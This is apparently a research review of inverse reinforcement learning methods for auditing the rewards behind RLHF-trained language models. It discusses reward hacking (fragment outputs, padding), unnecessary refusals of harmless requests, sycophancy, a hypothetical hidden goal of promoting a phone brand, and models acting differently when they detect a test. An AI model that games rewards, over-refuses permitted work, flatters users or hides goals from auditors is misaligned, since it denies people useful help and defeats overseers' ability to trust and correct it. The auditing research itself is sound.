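Patel and colleagues prove that their stricter requirements reduce the number of rewards that fit the data, and present this as a reduction in ambiguity. But a smaller set is better only if it still contains the reward used in training. Suppose that reward scored two answers almost equally, and the trained model happened to produce the slightly worse one. Requiring a clear margin in favour of that answer excludes the training reward. The researchers acknowledge that their method can wrongly treat a near-tie as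 an error.

### A distribution over training rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian IRL to show how much ambiguity remains. Their reward is again a weighted sum, R(o) = θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is the model's internal representation of the answer. The *prior* describes what the analyst believes about the weights before seeing any answers:

p(θ) = N(0, σ₀² I)

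This is a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread for every weight. The *likelihood* is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the trained model's answer o⁺ as preferred to the earlier model's answer o⁻:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−α θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))) )

Here α sets how reliably the better answer wins. Training doesn't improve every answer, and the formula allows for exceptions. The *posterior* combines the two:

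p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × the product of these probabilities over all pairs

Suppose there is only one weight, initially equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. In the first pair, the trained model's answer scores 2 higher on the feature. With α = 1, the probability of preferring that answer is 12%, 50% and 88% under the three weights, respectively. After this pair, the weights' posterior probabilities are 8%, 33% and 59%. After a second pair with the same difference, they are 1%, 24% and 75%.

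The posterior over a whole vector of weights has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The method was tested on models trained to be less toxic and on models trained to be more helpful, with a known reward in each case. A pair of answers counts as correct if the recovered reward gives a higher score to the trained model's answer. The third column shows how often the reward ranked a good text above a bad one when it scored each text separately.

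| Training goal and model | Correct pairs | Good texts ranked above bad |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxic, Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 83% |
| Less toxic, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 92% |
| More helpful, Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 70% |
| More helpful, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 70% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Toxicity was much easier to recover with the larger model, but recovery of helpfulness barely changed. One possible reason is that the reward depends only on the answer. People can often recognise a toxic reply without seeing the question, but they need the question to judge whether "Yes, twice a day" is helpful.

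Bou and colleagues then retrained a model on the average weights from each round, for the toxicity task only. With the weights from the first round, the model scored well by exploiting flaws in the reward, which is called reward hacking. It avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the weights from later rounds, it wrote coherent sentences and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained on the true reward.

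This is stronger evidence than the classification scores, because training pushes a model towards answers that the recovered reward may never have been tested on. It still doesn't check the stated uncertainty, since retraining uses only the average of the distribution.

### Does a narrower distribution mean a truer reward?

Bou and colleagues measure the width of the posterior by its log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For the smaller Llama model, it was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds. This fall of 701 is the sum of small changes in many weights. With 1,000 weights, for example, halving every variance would lower the total by 693.

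The posterior became much more certain but no better at predicting the trained model's preferences. The share of correct pairs fell from 76.0% to 75.2%, although the ranking of single texts improved from 80% to 83%.

Exact Bayesian updating over five rounds gives the same posterior as one calculation with all the data, so any extra narrowing must come from seeing more data or from the approximation. The approximation gives each weight its own bell curve, which ignores correlations between weights and tends to make the posterior too narrow.

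Bou and colleagues report that the probabilities the reward assigns to pairs are reliable, with an average squared error of 0.053, but their figures are inconsistent. Each pair that the reward ranks wrongly has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the quarter of pairs it gets wrong should alone bring the average to at least 0.06.

Even a correctly calculated posterior can narrow around the wrong explanation, because it measures uncertainty about the weights on the chosen features but not about whether those features are the right ones. Suppose the training reward penalised insults, but the only available feature is a count of swear words. The trained model swears less because many insults contain swear words. As the pairs accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a penalty for swearing, and an auditor could become almost certain of this penalty without learning that the reward also penalised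 polite insults.

To test whether the uncertainty is informative, Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tried to identify the affected answers using three scores. The answers' toxicity ranked an affected answer above a clean one 55–58% of the time, and the average recovered reward did so 63–70% of the time. The uncertainty about the reward did best, at 86–88%.

This shows that the method can flag unusual text. To compute the uncertainty for an answer, the method squares each feature, multiplies it by the variance of that feature's weight, and adds up the results. The uncertainty therefore rises whenever an answer's features are far from average, which also explains its 0.989 correlation with distance from the training data. But if the trained model had learned to use a keyword as a shortcut, that keyword would appear throughout the data and wouldn't look unusual.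 The planted cues therefore don't show that the method would find a shortcut the model had learned.

### Picking out the trained model's answer

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate neural network to serve as the reward. For each prompt, the network learns to tell one answer by the trained model apart from several by the earlier model, called the baseline. Its scores estimate how much RLHF changed the probability of each answer.

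To see why, call the baseline's probability of an answer π₀ and the trained model's probability π₁. Suppose the candidates are answers 1 to n, and answer i came from the trained model. The probability of drawing this set is

π₁(i) × the product of π₀ over all the other answers

We can rewrite this as

( π₁(i) / π₀(i) ) × the product of π₀ over all the answers

The second factor is the same whichever answer came from the trained model, so it cancels when we compare the candidates:

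P(answer i came from the trained model) = ( π₁(i) / π₀(i) ) / ( sum of the same ratio over all candidates )

The network gives answer i a score R(i) and a probability of exp(R(i)) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all candidates. The best possible network makes the two formulas agree, which requires

R(i) = log( π₁(i) / π₀(i) ) + a constant for the prompt

As with Bradley-Terry scores, only the differences matter, so the constant remains unknown.

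| Answer | Baseline probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Chance that it is the trained model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 2 | 57% | 0.69 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 | 29% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 14% | −0.69 |

Answer B is the baseline's favourite of the three, but its reward is lower than A's because training didn't make it more likely.

This ratio is related to the training reward because RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the baseline. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy is

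π₁(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp( training reward / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. The log ratio is therefore the training reward divided by β, minus log Z, which is constant for each prompt. An analyst can recover which of two answers to the same question the reward preferred, but not whether it preferred a good poem to a good recipe.

The second derivation assumes that RLHF found the best policy. If training stopped early or went wrong, the network still recovers the log ratio, but the ratio no longer equals the training reward. A log ratio exists for any two models that can give the same answers, even if no reward produced the difference between them. The ratio can just restate behaviour, like the reward that Rawat and Rust built from the logarithms of an agent's choice frequencies.

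Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the baseline. The paper's introduction gives a rank correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards in every case, but its results range from 0.81 to 0.89 and average about 0.86. The recovered rewards agreed with the true ones on 84–88% of pairs.

The researchers also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to the original models' answers 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. In one comparison, a method that learned directly from the pairs of answers, without a separate reward, did slightly better (49.6% against 48.1%). Copying the model therefore doesn't require a separate reward, but having one gives an analyst something to examine.

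### A scorecard for reward hacking

To take the reward apart, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They apply it to h, the reward network's last internal layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so rewriting h in terms of features also divides the reward among them:

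R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the answer, and ωᵢ is how much reward that feature earns. Only a few features are present in any one answer, so the breakdown is short. For example, a long-winded answer might get 1.8 for addressing the question, 1.5 for repeating itself and −0.2 for a factual error.

The method needs known examples of reward hacking to find the features responsible for it. It compares each feature's average contribution to the reward in those examples with its usual contribution, and flags the feature if the two differ by more than two standard deviations. Suppose repetition contributes 1.5 on average in the examples and usually contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference is 3 standard deviations, so the method flags repetition. Addressing the question might contribute 2.0 in the examples, but the method doesn't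 flag it if it usually contributes 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

GPT-4o then labelled the flagged features from the text in which they were strongest. For models that had learned to write overlong answers, the 22 features fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For models that refused too many requests, the 19 features covered refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety. These labels are readable, but GPT-4o based them on text from the known examples of hacking, so the features may have other meanings in other text.

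The total reward from the flagged features also works as a detector. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a hacked answer above an ordinary one. The simple rules, such as using an answer's length to detect padding, were specific to each problem.

| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Original reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an artificial reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
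| Overlong answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Unnecessary refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The flagged features did best throughout, but the method had an advantage because it chose them using labelled examples of the same kind of hacking. An ordinary classifier trained on those examples would be a fairer baseline.

Retraining provides better evidence that the features matter. When the researchers penalised the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. A general loss of caution would have reduced both kinds of refusal.

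The method needs about 100 to 500 known examples of each kind of hacking, so it can explain problems people have already noticed. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suited to unanticipated ones.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

An analyst can avoid unnamed features by starting with a model of how people decide. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical scenario, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake. The language model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses one of eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing".

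The value of a reply is a weighted sum of three parts:

- *Informational value* is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true number of stars.
- *Social value* is the number of stars that the listener will infer on average.
- *Presentational value* is higher when the reply makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness.

As in the Boltzmann model, the speaker usually picks replies of higher value. Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 80% and infers 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" gives one star a probability of 30% and infers 2.4 stars on average. If we ignore presentation, a speaker with weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness values "terrible" at 0.20 and "not amazing" at −0.12. A speaker with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 values them at 0.63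 and 0.96, and so prefers "not amazing".

Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The fitted weights favored appearing honest over appearing kind more strongly in models that reasoned before answering than in models that didn't. But most of these comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so reasoning may not be the cause.

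When the researchers prompted the models to make the listener feel good, the weights on information and actual kindness were low, and the weight on appearing kind was high. The researchers interpret this pattern as sycophancy. The prompts changed the models' weights more than similar instructions had changed people's.

The researchers also tracked two open models, Qwen and Llama, across eight combinations of model, preference data and training method. Training on data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions generally led to a higher weight on information than data that emphasised harmlessness. But the original differences between Qwen and Llama persisted, and seemed to matter more than the choice of data. A model's values after RLHF therefore can't be inferred from its training reward alone. The before-and-after methods deliberately exclude what the model already valued, so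 they can recover what the model learned from RLHF but not everything that guides its answers.

These weights are much easier to read than weights on a network's internal numbers, but the analyst can find only the values that the psychological model includes. If a language model chose replies because they were common in online reviews, the method would still describe its choices in terms of honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues tested the fitted weights on new data and found an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. They acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better, and that the method doesn't easily extend from multiple-choice replies to ordinary conversation.

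### Auditing a model with an unknown goal

In the IRL experiments, the researchers knew the training reward and chose prompts to suit it. Suppose a developer trained a model to be less toxic and also to recommend a particular brand of phone. An auditor who used only prompts likely to produce toxic answers might correctly recover the penalty on toxicity and never see a recommendation. Patel and colleagues also note that their reward may miss broader preferences the model has learned. In a harder test, auditors would receive two versions of a model without being told what had changed, and would choose the prompts themselves.

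Auditors also need the answers a model would give in ordinary use, but a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

The answers in these studies were also short. Those in the Alignment Auditor's toxicity experiments were about 20 tokens long, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Many language models now work as agents on long tasks in which early actions affect what they can do later. Treating such a task as one action leaves out most of the decisions, but splitting it into steps brings back the risk of assuming the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.
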